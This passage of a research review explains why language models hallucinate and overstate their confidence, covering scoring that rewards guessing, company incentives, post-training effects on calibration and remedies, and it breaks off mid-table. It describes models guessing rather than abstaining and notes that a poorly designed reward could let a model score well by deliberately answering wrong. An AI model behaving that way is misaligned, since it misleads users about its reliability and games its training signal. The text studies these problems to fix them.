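The supplement to the Nature article also describes a model that nearly meets the bound by memorizing every answer in the training data. For questions it has not seen answered, it abstains at the same rate as the training data and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its errors therefore fall on facts it never saw, and the singletons only help estimate the number of those facts. The 2023 version of the result included neither questions nor "I don't know" answers.

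Post-training could teach such a model to abstain whenever it would otherwise pick at random. Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training fails to do so because of how models are scored.

### When guessing beats abstaining

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best answer has probability $q$ of being right, answering earns $q$ points on average and abstaining earns zero. Answering therefore has the higher expected score whenever $q$ is above zero, even for a birthday guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Web search doesn't change this, because the model still gains by guessing when the search finds nothing.

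Now suppose a wrong answer costs $L$ points. Answering earns $q - L(1-q)$ on average, which is positive when

$$q > t = \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

The model should answer only if its confidence is above $t$. To set a particular threshold, a tester chooses $L = t/(1-t)$.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer if confidence is above | Average score for answering at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8 |
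| 1 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 |

Partial credit for abstaining has the same effect as a penalty for wrong answers. Adding $L$ to every score and dividing by $1+L$ gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and $t$ for "I don't know", without changing which choice is best. A penalty of 3 is therefore equivalent to three-quarters of a point for abstaining.

A small penalty for wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right, got 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right, got 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model ranks higher on accuracy alone, but the newer one ranks higher if each wrong answer loses more than 2/49 (about 0.04) of the point a correct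 answer earns.

This argument doesn't fully explain poor calibration. Right-or-wrong scoring penalizes abstaining, but it doesn't necessarily penalize hedging. If a grader looks only at the final answer, "I think it's Canberra, but I'm only 55% sure" earns the same point as "Canberra". Such scoring rewards neither sounding certain nor stating confidence accurately, so a separate preference for confident answers could determine how certain the model sounds. A test would need a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, to reward accurate stated confidence.

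### Benchmarks and open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks covering science questions, mathematics, reasoning, following instructions and software repair. Nine, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades responses to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Answering "I don't know" could earn some credit there, but the grading instructions suggest that it might score below a fair answer containing made-up details.

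The survey covered only ten benchmarks and dates from 2025. Since then, Artificial Analysis has included AA-Omniscience, which penalizes wrong answers, in its main index. According to Horokh and Rizzo, Anthropic used an evaluation in 2026 that gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The survey's finding probably still describes most tests, but penalties for wrong answers are no longer confined to specialist research.

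Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt open rubrics, which give the model the scoring rules for errors and abstentions. A question might come with the instruction to answer only if more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses three points. Some human exams have long worked this way, including India's JEE and older versions of the American SAT.

A penalty is less useful if the question doesn't state it. A cautious model does well if the hidden penalty is high and badly if it is low, so the ranking depends on a number the tester chose privately. If the question states the penalty, one model can do best at every penalty level by adjusting how readily it answers. The researchers call this behavioral calibration. Testers can check it by changing the threshold and seeing whether errors and abstentions change as they should, without asking the model to give its confidence as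 a percentage.

Their case study on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions tested whether open rubrics would reward a model that guesses less. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered every question twice. If a model judged that its two answers agreed, the system returned the first. Otherwise, it returned "I don't know".

With this consistency check, the models abstained more often and made fewer errors, but their accuracy also fell. This is because the check can replace a right answer with an abstention but can never correct a wrong one. A developer that added it would therefore fall in any ranking based on accuracy, however many errors the check removed.

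When an open rubric offered partial credit for abstaining, all four models abstained more often, and the check improved their net scores. Horokh and Rizzo report that the check lowered scores under closed rubrics, which don't disclose the scoring rule to the model, and they conclude that open rubrics align incentives better. The lower scores follow when the test scores only accuracy, but they need not occur under every closed rubric. For example, if a test applied an undisclosed penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, a check that lowered accuracy by ten percentage points and the rate of wrong answers by more than ten would still raise the model's score.

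Open rubrics also don't settle how a product should handle an ordinary question, which comes with no stated penalty. The ideal penalty might reflect the likely harm from a mistake, but Kalai and colleagues consider that impractical because it depends on the problem, the application and the users. Horokh and Rizzo contrast an elevator's maximum load with the meaning of an obscure abbreviation, and note that even a birthday can matter if a hospital uses it to identify a patient. Even if a model followed every stated threshold perfectly, the company would still have to choose a default for ordinary questions, and benchmark scores are only one of its concerns.

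### Whether laboratories select models by these scores

The argument explains released products only if developers train or choose models according to these scores. Kalai and colleagues document how the tests work, but not how companies make decisions. OpenAI writes that accuracy-only scoreboards motivate developers to build models that guess. As a developer, OpenAI is in a position to know, but it gives no example of a laboratory that chose a guessing model over one that abstained more.

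OpenAI's own comparison suggests that the pressure has limits. The company released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though the model was two points less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini, though its gains on other accuracy tests may have mattered more.

A laboratory could also tell its model to make its best guess on benchmarks and to abstain more readily in the chatbot. Scoring would then affect published results without making the product guess. The incentive to guess is stronger if test conditions have to match the product, or if developers reward the model in training with the same right-or-wrong scoring. Internal records of rejected candidate models would be good evidence of selection, as would training experiments that change only the reward.

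### Xing's commercial argument

Xing set out his case in a 2025 essay that Live Science republished from The Conversation. He accepts that different scoring would make models abstain, but thinks this would not be commercially viable for consumer companies. "Fixing hallucinations would kill the product," he told Science magazine, according to sciencehabit's Slashdot post, *AI hallucinates because it's trained to fake answers it doesn't know*.

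He starts by assuming that ChatGPT might say "I don't know" to 30% of queries, which he calls a conservative estimate based on the paper's analysis of training data. The preprint contains no such estimate. Its closest figure is the 20% in the birthday example, which is hypothetical and concerns facts in training data rather than users' questions. Even if every query asked for such a fact, the rate would be 20%, not 30%. If one query in ten did, and the model abstained on a fifth of those, it would abstain on 2% of all queries. Many people ask a chatbot to rewrite an email or explain an idea, and the singleton result gives no abstention rate for such requests.

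The true share could still be high for some users, depending on their questions, the model's knowledge and the threshold for answering. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of SimpleQA, but those questions are hard by design. The 30% figure has nevertheless spread. Science Norway's *Why does AI keep making things up that aren't true?* reports that a model would begin with "I don't know" about a third of the time, and attributes this to data in the article.

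Xing assumes that users would quickly abandon a chatbot that abstained this often. He cites an air-quality project in Salt Lake City, where people engaged less with displays that flagged uncertainty than with confident readings, even when the confident readings later proved inaccurate. He gives no figures, and the system flagged uncertainty during bad weather or equipment calibration, which may also have affected engagement. The example makes his assumption plausible, but it is weak evidence of how many chatbot users would leave. Experiments can test that more directly.

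He also treats "I don't know" as the only alternative to a confident answer. A chatbot unsure of a birthday could say "sometime in autumn", say what it does know, or ask a question. Some users who would reject a bare "I don't know" might accept one of these.

Xing's other main premise is that estimating uncertainty takes too much computation, because a model must generate and compare several possible responses. The SimpleQA check at least doubles the work of generating an answer. But a developer can also train a model to abstain in its first response, which needs no extra samples after training. OpenAI disagrees with Xing, saying that being calibrated requires much less computation than being accurate. For example, a small model that has learned no Māori can easily identify a question in Māori as one it can't answer. A model that has learned some Māori has the harder task of determining which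 of its answers are reliable. Xing's premise therefore applies to some methods more than others.

He makes an exception for finance, medicine, supply chains and chip design, where a wrong answer can cost far more than the extra computing, so his conclusion applies mainly to consumer products.

### When a company gains by answering

A simple model of the company's payoff shows which of Xing's assumptions matter most. Suppose an answer that the user believes is worth $b$ to the company, whether or not it is true, because the user stays satisfied for the moment. Abstaining costs the company $a$ in annoyance and lost use. If the user discovers an error and blames the product, the company loses $h$. Let $v$ be the share of wrong answers that lead to this loss. The company gains by answering when

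$$b-(1-q)\,v\,h > -a, \qquad\text{or}\qquad q > 1-\frac{a+b}{v\,h}.$$

For example, with $b=1$, $a=1$ and $h=10$, the company should answer only when its confidence is above 80% if users catch every error. If they catch half, the threshold drops to 60%. If they catch a fifth or fewer, the company gains by answering everything.

An error that a user discovers late costs the company less than one noticed at once, but more than one never noticed. A user who learns months later that an answer was wrong may have forgotten where it came from, or may already have paid for another year. Suppose users notice 30% of errors at once, 20% late, and the rest never, and that a late discovery costs the company half as much as an immediate one. Then $v$ is 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.40, and the threshold is 50%. A user for whom an error is four times as bad as a right answer is good would want a threshold of 80%.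 When an answer's chance of being right is between 50% and 80%, the company gains from giving it, but this user would rather not get it.

In this model, the incentive to guess is strongest where users are least able to check the answer. A user sees an error immediately when code fails to run, but may never notice a wrong date in a history essay. Competition can strengthen the incentive. If a rival chatbot answers everything, a user who gets an "I don't know" can switch to it, so $a$ rises.

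The same reasoning applies to tone, which right-or-wrong scoring mostly doesn't explain. Suppose each hedge loses the company $k$ because it makes the answer less appealing, but reduces the loss from a discovered error by $r$ because the user was warned. If the answer has probability $q$ of being right and users catch a share $v$ of errors, the company gains from hedging when $(1-q)\,v\,r > k$. With $k=0.2$ and $r=4$, a company whose users catch half its errors should hedge whenever confidence is below 90%. If users catch only a tenth, it should hedge only below 50%, so it would state many answers flatly despite a substantial chance that they are wrong.

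Business customers can change these numbers. A hospital or bank may test a product on its own records before buying and keep checking afterwards, which raises $v$, and losing a large contract raises $h$. If staff can take over uncertain cases, the vendor may lose nothing by abstaining. With $v=0.9$, $h=20$ and $a=0$, the threshold rises to about 94%. But a buyer that wants to replace those staff may dislike abstentions more than a consumer would, because a person must handle each one.

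Vendors already leave some of this choice to business customers. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) notes that Anthropic's developer guide suggests letting the model say "I don't know", while OpenAI's guide discusses how much accuracy is "good enough" for a working product. Amazon's cloud division sells a filter that it says can catch more than 75% of hallucinated responses.

Legal liability adds an expected cost $d$ to each wrong answer, so the threshold becomes $1-(a+b)/(vh+d)$. In the consumer example, a company whose users caught only a fifth of errors gained by answering everything, but an expected legal cost of 8 per wrong answer would raise its threshold to 80%. Someone still has to discover the error before suing, but one successful claim could cost more than many canceled subscriptions.

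The company that built a model may not be the one that pays for its errors. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting court cases that they believed were real but a chatbot had invented. *New sources of inaccuracy* cites Air Canada, whose chatbot misled a customer. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him. Such a ruling gives the airline a reason to demand a more cautious chatbot, but it affects the chatbot's developer only if the airline can recover the loss from that developer or switch to another.

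## Training experiments on where overconfidence comes from

If the rewards in training make models overconfident, a model should be better calibrated before post-training than after it. Researchers can check this when they have both the base model and the finished version.

### Early comparisons

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest base model's token probabilities matched its accuracy well. After preference training, the models looked badly miscalibrated, but a single adjustment largely fixed this on three different tests. The researchers raised the temperature $T$, a setting that flattens a model's probabilities, from 1 to 2.5. Each option's probability $p_i$ then becomes

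$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

If a model gives 97% to one option and 1% to each of the other three, a temperature of 2.5 lowers the 97% to about 68% without changing the order of the options. Since one setting worked on all three tests, preference training seems to have exaggerated these models' probabilities in a consistent way, without destroying the information in them. Kadavath and colleagues cautioned that more intensive training might do damage that adjusting the temperature can't undo.

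OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison of calibration before and after post-training. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the base model's token probabilities were "highly calibrated", and post-training made their calibration significantly worse. The two versions did about equally well on multiple-choice exams, so lost ability doesn't explain the change. But ChatGPT users never saw these probabilities. Tian and colleagues found in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) that GPT-4's stated probabilities were substantially better calibrated than its token probabilities, even after a temperature correction. The report's plots are therefore weak evidence about the confidence users saw.

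In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison from single-letter answers to free-form ones. They had each model answer a question many times, grouped answers with the same meaning, and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. If seven out of ten answers mean "Paris", confidence is 70%. They tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four question sets. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but instruction-tuned models were not.

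Their explanation is that pretraining removes errors that are easy to correct. Suppose a base model is right only 60% of the time when 70% of its samples agree. It could lower its training loss by moving some probability away from its most common answer in all such cases, so pretraining should teach it to do that. To make that shift, the model has to predict, before it writes the first word, how likely it is to reach each answer. This is hard when it will reason at length before answering, and base models did lose their reliable calibration when they reasoned step by step. Step-by-step reasoning can therefore disrupt this kind of calibration even without preference training.

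### Six open models before and after instruction tuning

A finished chatbot has had more training than its base model, and it also receives each question inside a chat template, the markup that divides a conversation into user and assistant turns. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) separated the effects of training and template by testing instruction-tuned models with and without the template. They used MMLU questions and measured confidence by token probability.

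| | Base accuracy | Tuned accuracy, with template | Base ECE | Tuned ECE, no template | Tuned ECE, with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
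| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Every model became more accurate and worse calibrated. Average ECE rose from 0.062 to 0.220. The training accounts for about five-sixths of that increase, and the template accounts for the rest. Gemma 3 4B did worst, with 58% accuracy and an ECE of 0.42, which is about what a model with that accuracy would score if it gave nearly 100% confidence to every answer it chose.

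Almost all the reported accuracies are multiples of 1/285, which suggests that the test had about 285 questions. With ten evenly filled bins, a perfectly calibrated model would show an ECE of about 0.06 on a sample that small. The base models' true calibration error may therefore be close to zero, but most of the increases after tuning are too large to be due to chance.

Base models did much worse when they had to state a percentage. The researchers asked for confidence in each of the four options in turn, and average ECE was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the tuned ones with the template. Post-training added to the error, but the base models already had well over half as much error as the tuned ones. Some of the base models' error may reflect difficulty with the task itself, since they weren't trained to follow such requests. In the comparison described earlier, Terranova and colleagues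 found that stated numbers were better calibrated after instruction tuning, so the effect of post-training on stated confidence isn't consistent across studies.

The tuned models were also more confident in answers that appeared to be their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed an identical answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's, then asked how likely it was to be right. On average, confidence was 18 percentage points higher for the assistant's answer when models stated a percentage, and 27 points higher when they chose a phrase such as "somewhat high". Confidence in four mutually exclusive options should add up to 100%, but the average totals were between 135% and 243% for the user's answers and between 198% and 315% for the assistant's, depending on how the researchers asked.

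GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with gaps of 8 to 22 points. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct. That would make some sense if the model had chosen the answer, but the researchers inserted every option into its turn, including those it would have rejected. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would have the opposite effect, raising the model's confidence in the user's answers.

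Fine-tuning doesn't always make calibration worse. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared LLaVA and Qwen-VL models, which handle both images and text, before and after fine-tuning. Calibration improved on more question sets than it worsened on.

### How preference training can amplify a small bias

Raters who compare two answers may favor the one that sounds surer, especially if they can't check the facts. The developer then fits a reward model $R$ to their choices by minimizing

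$$-\log\sigma\bigl(R(\text{chosen})-R(\text{rejected})\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ converts a difference in scores into a probability. Suppose pairs of answers differ only in tone and raters pick the assured version a share $f$ of the time. The loss is then lowest when the assured version scores higher by $\Delta=\ln\frac{f}{1-f}$.

Next, the developer trains the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for departing from its earlier behavior. If training reaches the optimum, the odds of an assured answer become

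$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before}\times e^{\Delta/\beta}.$$

If raters pick the assured version 55% of the time, $\Delta$ is 0.20. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds rise by a factor of 7.4, so this slight preference would move a model from giving assured answers half the time to giving them 88% of the time. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so assurance increases on wrong answers as much as on right ones. In practice, training may stop short of the optimum, and answers differ in much more than tone.

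Preference training would reduce confidence if raters preferred caution. OpenAI notes in its GPT-4 report that this training can also make a model too cautious on harmless requests, including by "excessively hedging".

### What reward models and raters favor

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favor confident answers regardless of quality. They took pairs of answers from an existing test of reward models and added a random confidence score to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When the two answers were identical, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even if the original test had marked that answer as the worse of its pair. When the worse answer had a high score and the better answer had a low one, the reward models chose the worse answer much more often than they had without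 the scores.

Leng and colleagues then trained language models against such a reward model. They report that ordinary preference training made calibration worse, but their results are mixed. ECE fell in nine of twelve comparisons for Llama3-8B. It rose on five of six question sets when Mistral-7B answered directly, each time by less than 0.02.

Much of Llama's improvement in calibration came from rising accuracy. When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On grade-school math problems with written reasoning, this gives an average confidence of 98.5% before preference training and 99.6% after. ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26 because accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. Confidence was already near its ceiling before preference training, so most of this model's overconfidence must have come from an earlier stage.

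Another version of the experiment isolates the reward model's influence. Ordinary preference training rarely asks for a confidence score, so the reward model's bias toward high scores has little chance to act. When the researchers added a request for a score to a quarter of the single-turn training prompts, it had a direct effect. These are the results for Llama3-8B on a set of common-sense questions, with average confidence calculated as above:

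| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 71.8% | 0.208 | 93% | 0.589 |
| Ordinary preference training | 76.4% | 0.173 | 94% | 0.582 |
| With requests for confidence | 77.5% | 0.222 | 99.7% | 0.511 |
| Same requests, corrected reward model | 77.1% | 0.121 | 89% | 0.557 |

With the requests added, the model's stated confidence was almost total on both right and wrong answers, and its AUROC dropped close to the chance level of 0.5. The corrected reward model had extra training to reward high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. The last two rows used the same training prompts, so the difference between them is good evidence that a biased reward model can make a language model overconfident.

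Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, studied how models express confidence in words rather than numbers. They compared three models in the GPT-3 family, one from each stage of training. The base and instruction-tuned models used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the model with preference training used more expressions of certainty than hedges. Llama 2 models also shifted toward certainty between the base and chat versions.

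They also scored openings such as "I think it's" with a public reward model. Plain statements averaged 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. These openings contained no answer, so correctness couldn't have affected the scores.

The rating data behind that reward model show a much weaker preference. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected, and expressions of certainty appeared in 2.72% and 2.95%. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain text 9% more often than text with expressions of certainty. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty but don't favor explicit certainty, which corrects the usual claim that raters reward assured answers. The bias against uncertainty can still produce overconfidence, because an answer without a hedge sounds certain.

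The reward model seems to have exaggerated this bias. It scored plain statements 5.89 points higher than hedges, which, taken at face value, implies that raters would prefer the plain version 99.7% of the time, far more often than they did. Even the small bias in the ratings is hard to interpret, because people may hedge more in answers that are weak for other reasons, and raters could have rejected those answers for their content.

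Instruction tuning, which usually comes before preference training, may also cause overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zhu and colleagues that identified instruction tuning and synthetic training data as the main causes of miscalibration. That fits the case of Llama3-8B, whose confidence was near the maximum before any preference training. A model could learn to sound certain from example answers written that way, without any rater preferring that tone.

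### Accuracy signals and confidence circuits

A model that overstates its confidence may still hold better information about its accuracy internally. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, which reported the near right angle between accuracy and stated confidence, studied three model families with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers measured each model's accuracy on a question by having it answer 50 times, then trained a linear readout to predict that accuracy from the model's activations. On new questions, the readout explained about 55% of the variation in accuracy.

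The cosine similarity between the two directions (1 if they are identical, 0 if they are at right angles) stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Because many pairs of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, the researchers also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity. These sets were about as far apart as randomly chosen ones.

The cosine figure comes from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, so in this model the separation existed before post-training. Steering directions from base models also raised and lowered stated confidence in the post-trained versions. Preference training may therefore have pushed up a confidence signal that already had little connection with accuracy.

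In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They had instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 3 billion parameters answer questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. They took wrong answers that the models had rated highly and replaced each with the correct one. In some cases, the model was less confident in the correct answer than it had been in its own. By comparing activations before and after the replacement, the researchers traced which connections carried the extra confidence.

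A small circuit carried most of the signal. Keeping about 3,000 of more than 500,000 connections preserved at least 70% of it, and cutting those connections removed 74% to 79%. When Zhao and colleagues adjusted ten components in the circuit, ECE on a set of factual questions fell from 0.49 to 0.11 for Qwen and from 0.57 to 0.02 for Llama. On MMLU it fell less, by about a third for Qwen and half for Llama. Largely the same components mattered across all three question sets, and their activity depended little on whether the answer was right. The study didn't test base models, so it doesn't show whether post-training created the circuit, strengthened it or left it unchanged.

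A linear readout takes very little computation to run, so these results weaken the argument that better calibration must require a lot more of it. But the readout needs training on questions with known answers, and it may not work on other kinds of question. When Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they would answer correctly, the predictions were well calibrated on trivia but often poor on code and other unfamiliar tasks. They also point out that such a predictor may partly learn how hard questions are in general, instead of what a particular model knows.

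### Reasoning training and abstention

Abstaining is harder than reporting a confidence level, because a model has to decline to answer without being asked how confident it is. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 datasets of questions that call for abstention because they have no known answer, omit necessary details, or rest on false premises or outdated information. Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average, even in math and science, which this training targets. Larger models did little better than smaller ones.

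*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models have an internal signal of whether a problem can be solved, but often don't abstain when it can't. The failure may again lie in what the model expresses, rather than in that internal signal.

Tests of stated confidence seem to show the opposite. In the lifespan test by Michael and colleagues, reasoning models had about a quarter of the calibration error of ordinary chat models, and GPT-5's Brier score in *Confidence Bench* improved with more reasoning, up to a point. But every question in those tests had a correct answer or a known probability. A model can estimate its chance of success well on such questions and still fail to notice when a question has no answer. The GPT-5 result also comes from varying the reasoning effort of a single trained model, while Kirichenko and colleagues measured the effect of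 the training itself.

Developers often train reasoning models on problems with checkable solutions and reward them for correct answers. If every training problem has a solution, the model never gains by saying that one can't be solved, so it has the same incentive to guess that benchmarks create. This is a plausible cause of the drop in abstention, but testing it would require training two otherwise identical models, only one of which is given unanswerable problems and rewarded for abstaining on them.

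*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* also reports that reasoning makes stated confidence worse, but its experiment can't show this. When its models only had to rate their confidence, the directions for confidence and accuracy were weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When they had to rate their confidence and solve the problem in one response, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. The prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and the researchers recorded activations before the model began to write, so the result concerns only the combined request.

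### Applying the results to commercial models

Most of these experiments used open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, because outsiders need access to the base version or the activations. The leading commercial models are probably much larger, and they have different post-training. OpenAI's GPT-4 report named preference training but gave no other details of the training method. The later GPT-5.2 test compared two ways of presenting an answer to a finished model, so it did not measure how that model's calibration changed during training.

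Comparing a base model with its released version also can't separate the effects of the training stages in between, which may include instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on checkable problems. Leng and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the reward model, but they worked with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and about 20,000 training prompts. A company with a different reward model could get a weaker effect or the opposite one.

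The rating data are better evidence about training than about the market, because the raters were hired to compare answers and weren't customers deciding whether to renew a subscription. The public datasets that Zhou and colleagues examined also may not resemble the ratings that companies collect today. A developer could identify which training stage harms calibration by testing the model at each stage with the same questions and reporting both stated confidence and token probabilities. OpenAI published part of this comparison for GPT-4, with token probabilities from before and after post-training.

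## What better calibration costs in computation, accuracy and coverage

If post-training inflates a model's confidence, a developer can correct it afterwards or change the training. Some corrections only require dividing a few numbers by a constant, while others require generating every answer ten times. A product that abstains more often gives fewer useful answers. Someone also has to keep any correction up to date.

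### Rescaling confidence

The repair that needs the least computation is temperature scaling, which Kadavath and colleagues used to undo most of the miscalibration they saw after preference training. It flattens a model's probabilities by a fixed amount, set by the temperature. The developer runs the model on questions with known answers and chooses the temperature at which its probabilities best fit the results. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted a temperature of 3.3 for Google's Gemma 3 12B on questions with two options. At that temperature, a probability of 99% becomes 80%, and 90% becomes 66%.

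*SupportCal* (2026) notes that scaling never changes the model's answer, so accuracy stays the same. With two options, scaling also leaves the ranking of answers by confidence unchanged, so it can't improve discrimination.

Gains in calibration can still be large. *XDecideBench* (2026) tested a 27-billion-parameter model on sorting requests in twelve languages. A single temperature, fitted only on English examples, lowered the model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.132–0.199 to 0.029–0.088.

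This form of the repair needs token probabilities for a fixed set of options, which chatbot users rarely see. When a model states its confidence, a company can keep a table of how often answers at each stated value were right, and show users the measured rate instead of the stated one.

### Asking for a probability

Asking for a confidence number adds only a few words to each answer and works with any model, but the size of the calibration error depends on the question. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested nine models, all now old. GPT-4o had an expected calibration error of 0.45 on the hard SimpleQA questions, where it got 35% right, and 0.07 on the easier TriviaQA questions, where it got 90% right. If it was overconfident on both, subtracting 45 points from its stated confidence would correct the average on SimpleQA but leave it about 38 points too low on TriviaQA.

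Psychologists have found that people become less overconfident when they consider alternative answers, so Chhikara gave the models three wrong options alongside the right one. GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) fell to 0.037 on SimpleQA, but its calibration became slightly worse on TriviaQA. A live product can't use this method, because it would need the right answer to put on the list.

More elaborate requests for a confidence score add little. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of getting a score from three open reasoning models. Three of the six methods used a second pass to review the model's reasoning, and none of those three raised average AUROC by more than 0.02 over simply asking for a score.

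### Reading internal signals

Probes, such as linear readouts of a model's activations, take very little computation to run. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while Llama models were still writing. On long answers from the 70-billion-parameter model, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, versus 0.71 for semantic entropy, a method that compares several complete answers.

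Sampling does better in some other tests. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) found that semantic entropy, a sampling method, outperformed every single-pass method it tested on trivia and biomedical questions. In *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024), low-compute probes trained to predict semantic entropy also performed worse than the sampling methods.

Another method that takes little computation is to run one backward pass, the calculation used in training to work out how to adjust a model's parameters. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) reports that this was 46 to 107 times faster than sampling extra answers, not counting the time to write the original answer. A developer can therefore get a useful signal of uncertainty without sampling, although sampling sometimes gives a better signal.

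### Comparing several answers

Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by the share of sampled answers that agree with the most common one, a method known as self-consistency. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, also groups sampled answers by meaning, but it measures how widely they are spread over all the groups. A second model does the grouping by checking which answers imply each other. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula, in which $\hat p(C_k)$ is the estimated probability of group $k$:

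$$\text{SE} \approx -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\hat p(C_k)\log \hat p(C_k)$$

Suppose a chatbot is asked for Australia's capital ten times and answers Canberra seven times, Sydney twice and Melbourne once. The entropy of those shares is 0.80, compared with zero if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. The developer still needs labeled answers to convert the entropy into a probability. Neither method can detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

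*When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) puts the extra computation for semantic entropy at five to ten times that of a single answer. Reasoning models need the most, because every sample includes a long chain of reasoning. Del and colleagues found a method that needs less computation, which averages the model's stated confidence and the level of agreement between samples. If two samples agree and both state 90%, the combined score is 0.95. If they disagree, it is 0.70.

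| AUROC | Stated confidence, 1 sample | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Both, 2 samples | Both, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Other science and technical subjects | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities and other subjects | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

Combining both signals over two samples separated right answers from wrong ones better than using either signal alone over eight samples. This comparison measures discrimination, not calibration, so a product that displayed the combined score as a percentage would still have to rescale it to match how often its answers are right.

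### Training with a calibration reward

Training can improve stated confidence without any extra samples once the product is in use. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$. With $y=1$ for a right answer and $y=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (q-y)^2.$$

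The first term rewards accuracy and the second is the Brier score. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - \bigl[p(1-p) + (q-p)^2\bigr] = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence $q$ equal to $p$, the probability that its answer is right. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so in theory the model gives up no accuracy.

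The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier penalty. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could deliberately give a wrong answer, state 0% confidence and get a perfect score. The same problem can arise if the correctness term is kept but a logarithmic score replaces the Brier score. A model that gives an answer with a 30% chance of being right, and states 30% confidence, would then score −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would score zero.

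Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of those paragraphs so that the answer would often be uncertain.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | ECE on six other question sets | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 | 92 |
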